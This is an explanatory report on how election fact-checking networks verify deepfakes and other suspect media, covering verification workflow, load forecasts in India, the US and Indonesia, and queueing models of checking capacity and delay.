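# Human verification of synthetic media during elections: capacity, triage and delay

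## What election fact-checking networks do

In the weeks before an election, fact-checkers, journalists, forensic experts and volunteers try to work out which circulating recordings, images and videos are fake, and to tell voters in time. They did this work before generative AI existed, but now almost anyone can produce a convincing voice or face in minutes, while checking one is still slow, careful work. The question is whether people can check synthetic media as fast as it appears before a vote. A correct finding published after the polls close may still matter in a dispute over the result, but it cannot inform anyone's vote.

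AI-generated content takes up a growing share of this work. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) found that confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the checks that Full Fact, a leading British fact-checking charity, published from January 2025 to March 2026. A year earlier the figure would have been 8%. Both figures reflect what Full Fact chose to check, not what people were seeing.

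### The kinds of media a checker meets

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that generative AI has made or altered. Many are harmless. In *Year of elections*, Raina, who heads India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, describes clips from the public in which politicians appear to recite lines from Bollywood films.

A deepfake is synthetic media that misleads by realistically showing a person saying or doing things they never said or did. In 2025, Full Fact dealt with one in which the British prime minister seemed to announce a limit on how many flights a person may take each year.

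A cheapfake is a real recording that someone has cropped, spliced or slowed down with ordinary editing software, without AI. For example, slowing a candidate's speech enough makes her sound drunk.

Miscaptioned media is a genuine image or recording presented with a false date, place or meaning. On Indonesia's voting day in 2019, a video of an angry crowd in North Sumatra circulated as proof of fraud in the presidential election. CekFakta's *Playbook*, written by a coalition of Indonesian newsrooms and fact-checkers, describes how a reporter in the province asked the head of its election commission about the video and learned that it came from a local election the year before.

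*Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (Van Damme, 2025) uses "deepfake" as another name for synthetic media in general, while Raina's unit keeps the word for material that could harm or mislead. The unit classifies a video with an AI voice over conventionally edited pictures as a cheapfake. The definitions above depend on a recording's effect on its audience, not on why someone made it. Motive is a poor test because, as the US standards agency NIST warns in its introductory guide *Is This a Deepfake?*, the intent behind an edit is not easy to determine.

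A checker has to tell these kinds apart because the evidence that settles one may be useless for another. A detector, meaning software that estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered a file, would correctly have found nothing wrong with the North Sumatra video. A careless checker could have cleared the video on that basis without establishing its date, which was what mattered. For a cheapfake, the checker looks for the longer or unedited original. Many deepfake videos also have an original, since their makers start from real footage, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that comparing the two is often straightforward. An image generated entirely by AI has no original, so the checker looks for rendering faults, hidden watermarks and the absence of any other record of the event.

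Checkers also have to confirm that real recordings are real. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as fake benefits from what researchers call the liar's dividend. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) report that this was the issue in a third of the cases that reached the forensic response group of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, in 2024.

### Who does the checking

A verification network is a set of people and organisations, with fact-checking organisations at its core, that pass suspect material to one another and publish findings. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and more than a third had five or fewer.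 In a team that small, one person may watch social media, answer readers, do the research and write the article.

Small teams therefore rely on each other. In the same survey, 58.4% of organisations said they had worked with partners at least monthly in 2025, up from 35.3% the year before. Newsroom coalitions such as CekFakta make this cooperation permanent. Members divide up suspect items, the reporter nearest the scene investigates, and all members publish the result.

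Tiplines are phone or messaging numbers, often on WhatsApp, to which the public sends things for checking. They bring in material that no journalist would otherwise see. Forensic laboratories in universities and companies examine the files themselves. Few fact-checkers employ forensic specialists, so groups like WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force connect them with outside experts. Most checks don't involve expert analysis, which contributed to only 19 of the 112 British cases that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied.

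Platforms decide what appears beside the posts they host. Meta pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram, though it ended that programme in the United States in 2025. X relies on its users to write and rate Community Notes, the short corrections it shows under posts. The general term for such a correction is a crowd note.

### One recording, from arrival to correction

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, describe four steps that fact-checkers follow in much the same way everywhere: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict, and writing and communicating the result. When checking a suspect recording before an election, they also have to obtain the file first and get the correction onto the post afterwards.

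Suppose a forty-second recording turns up at nine on a Thursday evening, three days before a Sunday vote. In it, a woman who sounds like Anna Weil, an invented candidate for prime minister, tells a donor that her party will close two rural hospitals after the election. Audio makes a good test case because it gives checkers the most trouble. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative reporters, cites the manager of WITNESS's response project, who said that fake audio seems to take the least effort to produce and to be the hardest to catch.

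Intake is the first step. The clip starts in a private WhatsApp group, where fact-checkers can't see it, so someone in the group has to send it to a tipline. A nurse does so at nine on Friday morning, after twelve hours in which nobody has begun work on it. Her message may then wait in a queue. In interviews for Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), fact-checkers around the world said that they received too many requests to answer individually, and that copying and sorting them by hand was slow. The person on duty looks for an existing check of the same recording, a step known as claim matching, and finds none.

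Then an editor decides whether to assign a reporter to the clip. This is triage, or choosing what to check first and what to leave. Full Fact (2025) says its team can go through only a tiny fraction of what people publish. The editor asks how far the clip has spread, what harm it could do, and whether a check would only advertise a rumour that few people have heard. Private chats have no public view count, so she cannot tell with any confidence how far the clip has spread. It is reasonable for her to wait for more tips, but the wait takes four hours. She gets three more and assigns the clip at one o'clock.

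Testing takes the longest. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, describes newsroom verification as a combination of source tracing, metadata, internal consistency and outside context, with a detector's score as only one part. The reporter tries to find who posted the clip first. A fact-checker in Senegal told Full Fact that identifying the source was half the work, but the Spanish organisation Maldita.es said material that starts on WhatsApp usually cannot be traced. The reporter also calls the Weil campaign, which issues a denial, but it would probably do so even if the recording were genuine.

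WITNESS (2025) notes that detectors are highly accurate on clear speech without background noise, but that most manipulated media online is not like that. The nurse's copy is a recording of another phone's loudspeaker, with a television on in the room, and the detector's score is inconclusive. An outside expert agrees to look overnight and asks for authentic samples of Weil's voice. Such samples are easy to find for a national politician but may be scarce for a local one. If the language is missing from the detector's training data, the result will be even less reliable. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) points out that a finding of "no sign of AI" would not rule out a human impersonator. The expert replies at ten on Saturday morning that the voice is probably cloned.

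To agree on a verdict, fact-checkers have to decide how strongly to word that "probably". *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that at PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, the reporter and an editor first agree on a rating, and two more editors then review it. Every organisation that Full Fact interviewed had at least one additional editor look at a draft, and some drafts went through as many as six layers of editing. This editing catches mistakes but takes hours. Verdicts usually carry some doubt. Of the 112 British checks, 33 stated without qualification that AI was involved, and another 13 said "almost certainly" or something close to it. The other 66 used weaker wording or did not judge the likelihood at all. The published checks probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because fact-checkers drop some inconclusive investigations. Weil's editors settle on "very likely AI-generated"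 at one in the afternoon.

Publishing a fact-check takes several steps. Readers want to know how fact-checkers reached their verdict, and Wojciak and anlen say that fact-checkers increasingly ask forensic experts for detailed explanations, even when the manipulation is obvious. Someone has to write these up in plain language, the text may need translating, and partner newsrooms need copies. A lawyer may also want to read the article. Some countries restrict election coverage in the last hours of a campaign. The article is published at four on Saturday, and the tipline sends the nurse a link.

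The clip has meanwhile spread to Facebook and X, and a correction on a fact-checker's website does not help people who see it there unless someone attaches the finding to the post. On Facebook, outside the United States, a partner organisation can rate the post so that Meta labels it. On X, a user has to write a note and enough other users have to rate it helpful. Copies with a new caption or a few seconds missing may escape both the label and the note. Nobody can attach a correction in the original WhatsApp group, so it gets there only if the nurse forwards it. The first label appears at eleven on Sunday morning, after voting has started.

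### Load, throughput and lag

A network's load is the number of distinct items needing a check that arrive per day. Five hundred forwards of the Weil clip may put five hundred messages in a tipline's queue, but they add only one item to the load. Throughput is the number of checks the network completes per day. If load stays above the most the network can complete, the backlog grows every day until the election.

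Lag is the time from a fake's first appearance to a published finding, or to a correction on the post. For the Weil clip, the finding took 43 hours and the correction 62. Two more reporters would raise the network's throughput, but they would not have shortened the first 12 of the 43 hours before the finding, which passed before the nurse sent her message. Average lag can mislead because it covers only finished checks, so a network that takes the easy items and leaves the hard ones will look quick.

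### Four elections

A disputed audio recording spread in the last days before Slovakia's early parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, so the case is mainly relevant to delays in verification.

Indonesia elected a president and its legislatures on a single day, 14 February 2024. CekFakta had been running for more than five years by then, so the election gives some indication of what an established coalition can handle.

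India voted in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024 and announced the result on 4 June. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened its tipline in March, less than a month before the first phase, and accepted audio and video from the public throughout the election.

During the campaign for the US election of 5 November 2024, X users could attach Community Notes to posts, and Meta was still paying American fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram.

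## Estimating how much synthetic media will arrive

A network has to forecast its load months before a vote because it recruits reporters, lines up forensic experts and opens a tipline based on that forecast. In the simplest method, an editor takes the number of items her team checked in the last comparable campaign, divides it by the number of days, splits the result by kind of media, and multiplies each part by the growth she expects. For miscaptioned footage the growth factor is probably close to one, and a small error does little harm. For synthetic media she has to guess how fast people will take up a new technology, and in 2024 some well-placed people guessed far too high.

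### India in 2024

Before India's general election, a team at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, which had developed the Itisaar detector, expected to process between 50,000 and 100,000 deepfakes. Over three months it processed about 800 to 1,000. The forecast was 50 to 125 times too high. The team had prepared for at least 540 files a day and got about ten. In *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024), Mayank Vatsa, the professor in charge, attributes the gap to the difficulty of making convincing fakes in Indian languages, so the low total probably reflects a shortage of deepfakes rather than a lack of time to process them.

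Jacob mainly examines the output of BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation that publishes in English, Hindi and Bangla. Between 1 March and 31 May 2024, BOOM produced 258 election-related checks, just under three a day. Only 12 involved AI, which BOOM lists separately as nine voice clones and three deepfakes. Another 111 dealt with old or unrelated footage that people had passed off as current, and 53 with manipulated material such as cropped videos and morphed images. BOOM had already debunked one video, of a man emptying paper slips from a voting machine, in December 2022, when people shared it as proof of fraud in a different state.

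Twelve AI items in three months is about one a week, but they did not arrive evenly. At least three of the voice clones spread in the days before Delhi voted. In one, the politician Swati Maliwal seemed to tell a YouTuber over the phone how she had been assaulted at the Delhi chief minister's residence. A network staffed for the weekly average would have been short of people in those days.

The Shakti collective, a Google-supported project in which more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms shared their checks, found even less synthetic media. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) reports that 2% of what the collective checked was AI-generated, although 86% was images or video. These figures each measure something slightly different. IIT Jodhpur counted files its team processed, possibly including repeat copies and clips unrelated to the election,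 while BOOM counted finished articles. That may be why IIT Jodhpur's total is about 70 to 80 times BOOM's for the same campaign.

An editor forecasting from BOOM's archive would have come much closer than Vatsa's team. BOOM published 97 AI-related checks in 2023 and 108 in 2024 (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*), so a forecast of no change would have been 10% low. The same method would have predicted about half the actual number a year later, when BOOM published 219. Extrapolation works until the tools or their users change, and an archive doesn't show when that will happen.

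### The United States in 2024

The American count with the clearest record is the Misinformation Dashboard of the News Literacy Project, a non-profit that teaches people to judge news. The dashboard collected 941 viral falsehoods about the presidential candidates and the voting process, and categorized them by technique. *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* reports that 6% involved AI. The most common technique, with 147 cases, was "sheer assertion", the project's term for a false statement made without any evidence.

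The project looked for falsehoods that had gone viral, so its 6% is a share of what spread, not of everything people made. That makes it more useful for planning, since a fake that nobody sees rarely needs a check. The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* gives the project's count from partway through the campaign, when 45 of 672 examples, or 7%, had used AI. Six per cent of the final 941 is between 52 and 61 items, so roughly 7 to 16 of the last 269 involved AI, or 6% at most. These counts show no sign of the surge many people feared in the last weeks.

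PolitiFact reached the same view in its review of the year. For *'Not the AI election'*, Tuquero (2024) interviewed researchers who had followed the campaign, including Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who said there had been no massive last-minute effort to mislead voters about polling places. Many of the viral items PolitiFact had checked were cheapfakes. Tuquero also cites Meta's statement that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated in 2024. This figure is not comparable with the dashboard's 6%, because Meta divided political AI content by fact-checked misinformation on every subject, including health hoaxes and celebrity rumours, which makes the share smaller than it would be among political posts alone.

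### Why the forecasts failed

Older ways of misleading voters were free and effective enough. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI had turned out not to be necessary. Donald Trump needed no fabricated footage to spread the false claim that immigrants were being brought in to vote. He repeated it in speeches and interviews, and by October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were worried about noncitizens voting. Foreign operations also relied on staged videos. In one that analysts tied to a Russian network, a real woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

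Language may also have limited the number of deepfakes in India. Vatsa pointed out that most deepfake research had focused on English, and that good fakes in Hindi or other local languages needed money and dedicated teams. The Forum on Information and Democracy makes the same argument about regional accents, and warned in December 2024 that the barrier would fall as costs did. But language cannot be the full explanation, because English speakers already had good tools. The New Orleans magician who cloned Joe Biden's voice for a robocall to New Hampshire voters said it took him twenty minutes and cost one dollar, yet hardly anyone copied him.

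Schiff credits precautions with limiting synthetic media. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, Meta required advertisers to disclose its use, and Meta and OpenAI both said that their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. The refusals are evidence that people tried to make such images, but not that they intended to deceive anyone with them. PolitiFact also easily got Meta's tool to make images that fitted the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets. The effect of the precautions is hard to estimate because no comparable election took place without them.

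These explanations lead to different forecasts. If old methods sufficed, the amount of synthetic media should stay low until using AI is as easy as recycling an old video. If the obstacle was a lack of good local-language tools, Vatsa's team was early and the amount will rise. If precautions kept it low, future amounts depend on whether companies and legislatures maintain them.

### Was the alarm overblown?

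Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make the fullest case that fears about synthetic media in elections were overblown. Their argument is mostly about persuasion. Voters come to a campaign with party loyalties and social ties that a clip seldom shifts. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also cite an experiment that removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 vote and detected no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. If professionals with billions of dollars influence so few people, an anonymous fake is unlikely to do better. Simon and Altay published their doubts in 2023, before the election results were known, which counts in their favour.

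Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* concedes that generative AI had changed less than people expected, but argues that even a small amount can do damage when someone uses it at the last minute to keep voters at home or to invent an event that is difficult to disprove. This is the best reply to the evidence on advertising, which measures average effects over weeks and is a poor guide to the effect of one false recording on the eve of a close vote. That evidence also doesn't cover the liar's dividend, which Brookings raises too. In August 2024 Trump said that a real photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. People also dismissed as AI an authentic picture of second cousins of Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, supporting Trump.

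A network can plan its staffing without knowing whether fakes change votes, because its load depends on how many doubtful items circulate. These include genuine pictures that someone has called fake, which can increase even if no new deepfakes appear. Simon and Altay stress how hard it is to reach an audience that already has too much to look at, so a tenfold rise in the number of fakes made should produce a much smaller rise in the number that spread widely enough to need a check.

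### The rise since 2024

BOOM's checks of AI content rose from 108 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, or from 8.35% to 20.5% of everything it published. Elections account for only part of this increase. Chowdhury classes 78 of the 219 as "AI slop", low-quality synthetic filler posted for engagement, such as pictures of Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival. Another 45 belonged to a deepfake campaign against Indian public figures, much of it after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. In the Bihar state election, 9 of BOOM's 77 checks (12%) concerned deepfakes of political leaders, while all AI items made up less than 5% of its checks in the 2024 general election. Nine cases are few, but this share grew by about the same factor as the AI share of BOOM's total output.

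American campaigns moved further. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted only $50,000 of AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project's first count for the 2026 midterms, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), was at least $19.7 million by late May. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified 164 ads worth just under $80 million by 4 September, and by 11 October the project had counted 220 ads worth $137 million. After the November vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a final figure of $187 million from Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 spending, and 90% of the ads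 came from Republican-affiliated groups.

Spending grew far faster than the work it created for checkers. The Wesleyan list grew by 56 ads between early September and 11 October, or about one and a half a day for the entire country, and some of those may have aired earlier. Many of the ads were also easy to check. In *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, Solender (2026) describes one in which an AI version of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announces that the ad was made with AI, and another in which the Tooth Fairy complains about the cost of living in New York. Ads with no label were harder, such as a series showing Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure.

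Campaigns paid for AI in 2026 even though cheap old methods still worked. The explanation that generative AI was unnecessary therefore held for 2024 but not for long, perhaps because AI footage had become a cheap way to make an ordinary attack ad. By June 2026, Tuquero, who had written PolitiFact's review, was reporting on an online ad with millions of views in which James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026) describes the ad as part of a wider change in political advertising. This does not refute Simon and Altay on persuasion, since a campaign can buy a lot of advertising that changes few minds.

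Language also seems to have been less of a barrier by then, partly because images contain no speech. During the Indian state elections of spring 2026, BOOM debunked an AI-generated security-camera image that placed a former member of parliament in a rival party's office. It also debunked AI images that made Prime Minister Narendra Modi's campaign stops look staged.

### What a count of debunks leaves out

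Most of these figures count finished checks, which makes them a poor measure of load. Suppose a team can complete ten checks a day. When six items arrive each day, it publishes six. If arrivals double to twelve, it publishes ten, so a 100% rise looks like 67%. If they double again to 24, it still publishes ten, and the archive shows no increase even though the team now misses more than half of what arrives. The count is therefore least accurate when checkers are overwhelmed, usually in the last days before a vote.

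BOOM's own totals may show some of this. If 108 checks were 8.35% of its output in 2024, it published about 1,290 that year, against 1,067 in 2025. Checks with no AI in them fell from roughly 1,185 to 848. There may have been less of the older kind of misinformation, AI items may have taken longer and crowded out other work, or BOOM may have had fewer people. If it had published as many checks in 2025 as in 2024, its 219 AI items would have been 17% of the total instead of 20.5%. Like Full Fact's figures, BOOM's share also depends on what its editors chose to check.

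A study of the campaign before Bangladesh's vote of 12 February 2026 reviewed published fact-checks and identified 72 cases of AI-manipulated content aimed at parties, politicians or the electoral process, roughly one a day. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes the study and reports that the volume overwhelmed the country's fact-checkers. If that is right, 72 is a minimum and the true number is unknown. The same caution applies to counts of published checks from Indonesia, and to AI's share of the posts that X users have given crowd notes, since volunteers only have time to annotate some posts.

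The alternative is to search the platforms directly. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the DAHRD foundation, based in the Netherlands, did this for the state election in Assam, in north-eastern India. Between November 2025 and early April 2026, the foundation found at least 432 AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram, with more than 45 million views in total. This method does not depend on fact-checkers being available. It also shows how unevenly views are distributed. A single Instagram account, Politooons, had 102 of the posts and 88% of the views, or nearly 400,000 views per post, while the other 330 posts averaged fewer than 20,000.

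Direct searches find some media that needs no check. During the Assam campaign, the ruling party itself posted an AI video of the chief minister shooting at images of two Muslim men, and he later defended it as symbolic, so neither its source nor whether the event was real was in question. Searches also miss private WhatsApp groups, where much of a tipline's material starts, and may count the same clip several times. The former Facebook engineer Frances Haugen told Xinhua that people get round moderation by changing a post slightly each time they make it. These altered copies raise the count of posts but add little checking work.

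The Wesleyan Media Project calls its total of AI ads an undercount, even though paid advertising should be the easiest synthetic media to count, because commercial trackers log what airs and what it costs. The project finds AI ads through news reports, on-screen disclaimers and its staff's own viewing, so it can miss a convincing ad that has no label or press coverage. Solender notes that 27 states require some disclosure and four more ban certain uses, while Georgia requires no disclosure, so the count is probably more complete in some states than in others.

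A network can better estimate its load by logging every distinct item that arrives, including those nobody takes up, and reporting both the number received and the number taken up. Two networks can also estimate how many fakes neither has found by comparing lists, as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again. If one newsroom has found 60 fakes, another 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 20, or 150, which suggests that both missed 60. The calculation assumes that the newsrooms search independently. In practice both chase whatever is going viral, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total is probably higher than 150.

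## Calculating whether the checkers can keep up

To plan for an election, a network needs to estimate how many checks it will face and how many it can finish. Indonesian fact-checkers released figures for both after the February 2024 vote, so their case shows how to do the calculation and where it goes wrong.

Septiaji Eko Nugroho chairs Mafindo, an Indonesian association that fights viral falsehoods of any kind. Mafindo founded CekFakta in 2018 with the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI) and AMSI, an association of online publishers. AJI's *Ross Tapsell* (2024) reports on a fact-checking summit in Palembang on 2 May 2024, eleven weeks after the vote. According to the report, Septiaji said there that the organisations around CekFakta could produce 400 to 500 checks a month. He said content farms, channels that turn out videos in bulk, could each post four or five videos a day. *The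 Spread of Hoax News Increases During the 2024 Election* (Fajriansyah, 2024) covers the same discussion and adds that there were tens of such accounts.

A capacity of 400 to 500 checks a month is 13 to 17 a day. Four accounts posting at that pace would be enough to fill it. The comparison is rough because it compares videos posted with articles finished. Some of the videos may be true, and many probably repeat one another.

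### CekFakta's output

CekFakta's coordinator, Adi Marsiela, told the summit the coalition's yearly output, and Septiaji gave the number of hoaxes Mafindo had found each year. The last column below is the ratio of the two. CekFakta's figures before 2023 are approximate.

| Year | Hoaxes Mafindo found | CekFakta articles | Articles per hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 997 | 600 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | 1,221 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
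| 2020 | 2,298 | 2,800 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 1,888 | 2,500 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 1,698 | 2,400 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 2,330 | 3,523 | 1.5 |

Between 1 January and 20 April 2024, CekFakta published another 2,268 articles, or about 20 a day. That is double the 2023 rate of just under ten a day. It also works out to about 610 a month, well above the 400 to 500 that Septiaji described as the limit.

The most likely explanation is that several newsrooms wrote up the same hoax. According to CekFakta's playbook, a member's fact-checks reach the shared site automatically through a feed, or someone in the newsroom picks them by hand, so two members that cover one hoax can add two articles. Perangin-angin and Tarigan (2025), in *The Movement Against Hoaxes in Indonesia*, interviewed 12 people from the three founding organisations and found that members also share the results of a check and can ask another member to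 repeat it when they have doubts.

The last column of the table fits this explanation. The number of articles per hoax rose every year while the coalition grew from 22 media partners to about 100. But newsrooms may also have found more hoaxes that Mafindo missed, and some articles cover claims candidates made in televised debates, which would not be on a list of hoaxes.

The clearest evidence comes from voting day, when the coalition separately counted 56 hoaxes and 107 articles, or 1.9 articles per hoax. At that ratio, the 2,268 articles would cover about 1,190 hoaxes, or 11 a day. At the 2023 ratio of 1.5, they would cover about 1,500, or 13.5 a day. Both rates are at or below the bottom of Septiaji's range. Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that Mafindo counted 347 hoaxes in January 2024, also about 11 a day.

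Septiaji may also have been describing an ordinary month, in which case the coalition worked faster during the campaign. Marsiela attributed the jump in output to the presidential race and a dispute over Sirekap, the election commission's vote-counting app. Funding also affects output. Alamsyah, Wijaya and colleagues (2024) report in *Jurnalisme Cek Fakta Melawan Disinformasi Pemilu 2024*, a collection of Indonesian research on fact-checking, that Meta paid two national news sites for checks and required at least 40 a month. One of the two, Tempo, paid its checkers by the article. The three local sites in the study had no dedicated team, and their reporters checked facts between other duties. An outlet with a quota has a reason to write up a hoax that another member has already covered. A local site with no money for checking may publish nothing, even about a hoax in its own district.

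A second article on the same hoax can be useful because it reaches another newsroom's readers, but it doesn't increase the number of hoaxes the network has dealt with. An editor who took 20 articles a day as her network's capacity would overestimate the number of hoaxes it can handle by a third or more.

### Fifty-six hoaxes in one day

*CekFakta.com Coalition Records 56 Hoaxes During Election Day* (Pribadi, 2024) describes the coalition's work on 14 February. Staff at 131 local and national outlets searched social media and messaging apps from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m., and the public could send suspect items to a WhatsApp tipline. A team of editors from AJI, AMSI and Mafindo made the final check on each finding.

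Field reporting was harder in 2024 than in 2019, when a reporter could settle the North Sumatra case by asking the head of the provincial election commission. Allegations of fraud were widespread in 2024, and Ika Ningtyas, AJI's secretary-general, said checkers could not rely on the authorities as direct sources and needed to verify more on the ground. Mafindo also worked with civil groups observing the vote.

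At the ordinary rate of about 15 checks a day, checking 56 hoaxes would take almost four days. The coalition checked them in a day by bringing in people who normally do other jobs, which it could not have kept up for weeks. Like other counts of finished checks, 56 is a minimum.

Perangin-angin and Tarigan divide the coalition's work into monitoring, selection, checking, editing and publication, and a network can finish no more checks than its slowest stage allows. If the editors worked the same fifteen hours as the outlets, they had to clear a finding every 16 minutes on average. More outlets searching for hoaxes would only have lengthened the editors' queue. Outside voting day, Mafindo requires two editors to approve each check, which probably limits its output as much as the number of people searching does.

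### Utilisation and Little's law

Utilisation is load divided by the most checks the network can complete. If Mafindo's 11 hoaxes a day in January were the whole load, and the network could complete 13 to 17 checks a day, utilisation was between about 65% and 85%. The true figure was probably higher, because Mafindo did not find every hoax.

Since the backlog keeps growing only when utilisation stays above 100%, it is tempting to conclude that any lower figure is fine, but a network at 95% can be very slow. To see why, it helps to start with Little's law, a result in queueing theory named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961:

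average backlog = arrival rate × average time in the system

The backlog here includes items that someone is working on as well as those still waiting. If 12 items arrive each day and each stays open for two days on average, the team will typically have 24 open items, today's 12 and yesterday's 12. An editor can also use the law to estimate how long her team takes to reach a finding without timing every item. If she counts 30 open items and 10 arrive each day, the average item takes three days.

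Little's law holds whatever order the team works in and however much the checks differ in length. But it requires a fairly steady period, in which the backlog is about as large at the end as at the start. In the last week before a vote the backlog usually grows, so an editor who divides open items by arrivals that week will underestimate how long the newest items will take.

### A worked example

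This illustrative example starts from Septiaji's figures. Thirty accounts each post 4.5 videos a day, for a total of 135, and the network can complete 15 checks a day. Utilisation is 900%, and the network can check 11% of the videos that arrive. Since "tens" of accounts could mean 20 or 90, that share could range from 17% to 4%. Over the 75 days of Indonesia's official campaign, 30 accounts would leave the network with 9,000 unchecked videos.

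The checkers' workload falls if most of the videos repeat a smaller number of claims, and there is good evidence that Indonesian hoaxes did. *Melindungi Pemilih dari Disinformasi, Kolaborasi Multipihak Belum Efektif* (2024), a newsletter by the civil society coalition Koalisi Masyarakat Sipil Lawan Disinformasi Pemilu, reports that the communications ministry had counted 238 election hoaxes in 3,087 posts by 31 January 2024, or about 13 posts per hoax. The state cyber agency, which counted differently, reported 549 pieces of misinformation on 91 issues, or about six per issue. The example assumes ten videos per claim, so 135 videos a day leave checkers with 13.5 distinct claims if claim matching catches every repeat.

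With 13.5 claims a day and a capacity of 15, the network is 90% utilised and can in principle check everything. How long a finding takes depends on how the claims arrive. The simplest queue model treats the network as a single checker who works around the clock, handles claims in order of arrival and averages 96 minutes per check. It assumes that claims arrive at random and that some checks take longer than others. The average time from a claim's arrival to its finding is then one day divided by the difference between daily capacity and daily load. That difference is 1.5 checks, so the average is two thirds of a day, or 16 hours.

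| Distinct claims per day | Utilisation | Average time to a finding | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 3 hours | 1 |
| 12 | 80% | 8 hours | 4 |
| 13.5 | 90% | 16 hours | 9 |
| 14.5 | 97% | 48 hours | 29 |
| 15 or more | 100% or more | keeps rising | keeps rising |

The backlog column follows from Little's law: 13.5 claims a day times two thirds of a day is nine.

The delay occurs because claims arrive unevenly. On some mornings five come in within an hour, and on some afternoons none do. The team cannot use a quiet afternoon to check claims that have not arrived yet, so it has to work through the next cluster with whatever spare capacity it has then. At 50% utilisation it can catch up quickly, but at 90% it has room for only one and a half extra checks a day, and a busy morning can delay findings for most of a week.

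For the same reason, the effect of one more claim depends heavily on how busy the network is. Going from 7.5 to 8.5 claims a day adds about half an hour to the average time to reach a finding, while going from 13.5 to 14.5 adds 32 hours. Extra capacity also helps most when the network is busy. If a network with 13.5 claims a day could complete 16 checks instead of 15, its average would fall from 16 hours to under 10. A fast team therefore has to be idle part of the time, which is hard to justify to a funder. Global Voices' *The political economy of fact-checking in Indonesia* (2025) reports that donors, largely social media platforms, pay for most of the checking there. A platform that pays for a monthly minimum of articles is funding output rather than spare capacity.

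The load can also rise faster than budgets. UGM, an Indonesian university, reports that in February 2026 Septiaji warned of AI agents that could spread disinformation automatically, and called for AI tools in monitoring and verification. More accounts would not necessarily produce more distinct claims, but if they did, a network already running at 90% of capacity would have almost no room to check them.

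### Where the model breaks down

A real network has many checkers working side by side. If 15 checkers each need a full day for one check, together they still complete 15 a day, but at 13.5 claims a day the average finding now takes about 34 hours, with 24 hours for the check and 10 of waiting. At 7.5 claims a day the waiting falls to a couple of minutes, but the finding still takes 24 hours. Spare capacity shortens the queue but not the time a reporter spends waiting for a forensic expert to reply. In the Weil example, the expert's overnight analysis would have taken just as long if the network had had no other work.

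The rate at which claims arrive also varies over a campaign. The communications ministry counted 160 election hoaxes between 17 July 2023 and 6 January 2024, just under one a day. By 31 January it had counted 78 more, about three a day. The ministry may have been searching harder, but it is reasonable to plan for a threefold rise in the weeks before a vote. A network running at 50% of capacity in the autumn would then be at 150%. If it could check 15 claims a day and received 22.5, its backlog would grow by 7.5 claims a day and exceed 100 by the vote two weeks later.

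Recovery from a surge also depends on spare capacity. If 56 hoaxes had arrived on voting day and the network had completed its usual 15 checks, 41 would have been left. The network would have needed 27 days to clear them with a normal load of 13.5 new claims a day, or five and a half days with 7.5. In Indonesia, the official result came about five weeks after the vote, and hoaxes about the count kept circulating during that time.

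Some checks also take much longer than others. Direktorat Pengendalian Ruang Digital's *Laporan Isu Hoaks* (2026), an Indonesian government collection of hoaxes, includes a video of police stopping a funeral procession to issue a traffic fine. Checkers settled it with one detector, which gave a 99.9% chance that the video was made with AI, and a keyword search that found no credible report of the event. Disputed audio takes far longer, and Septiaji told the Palembang summit that confidence in the tools for checking it was only about 70%.

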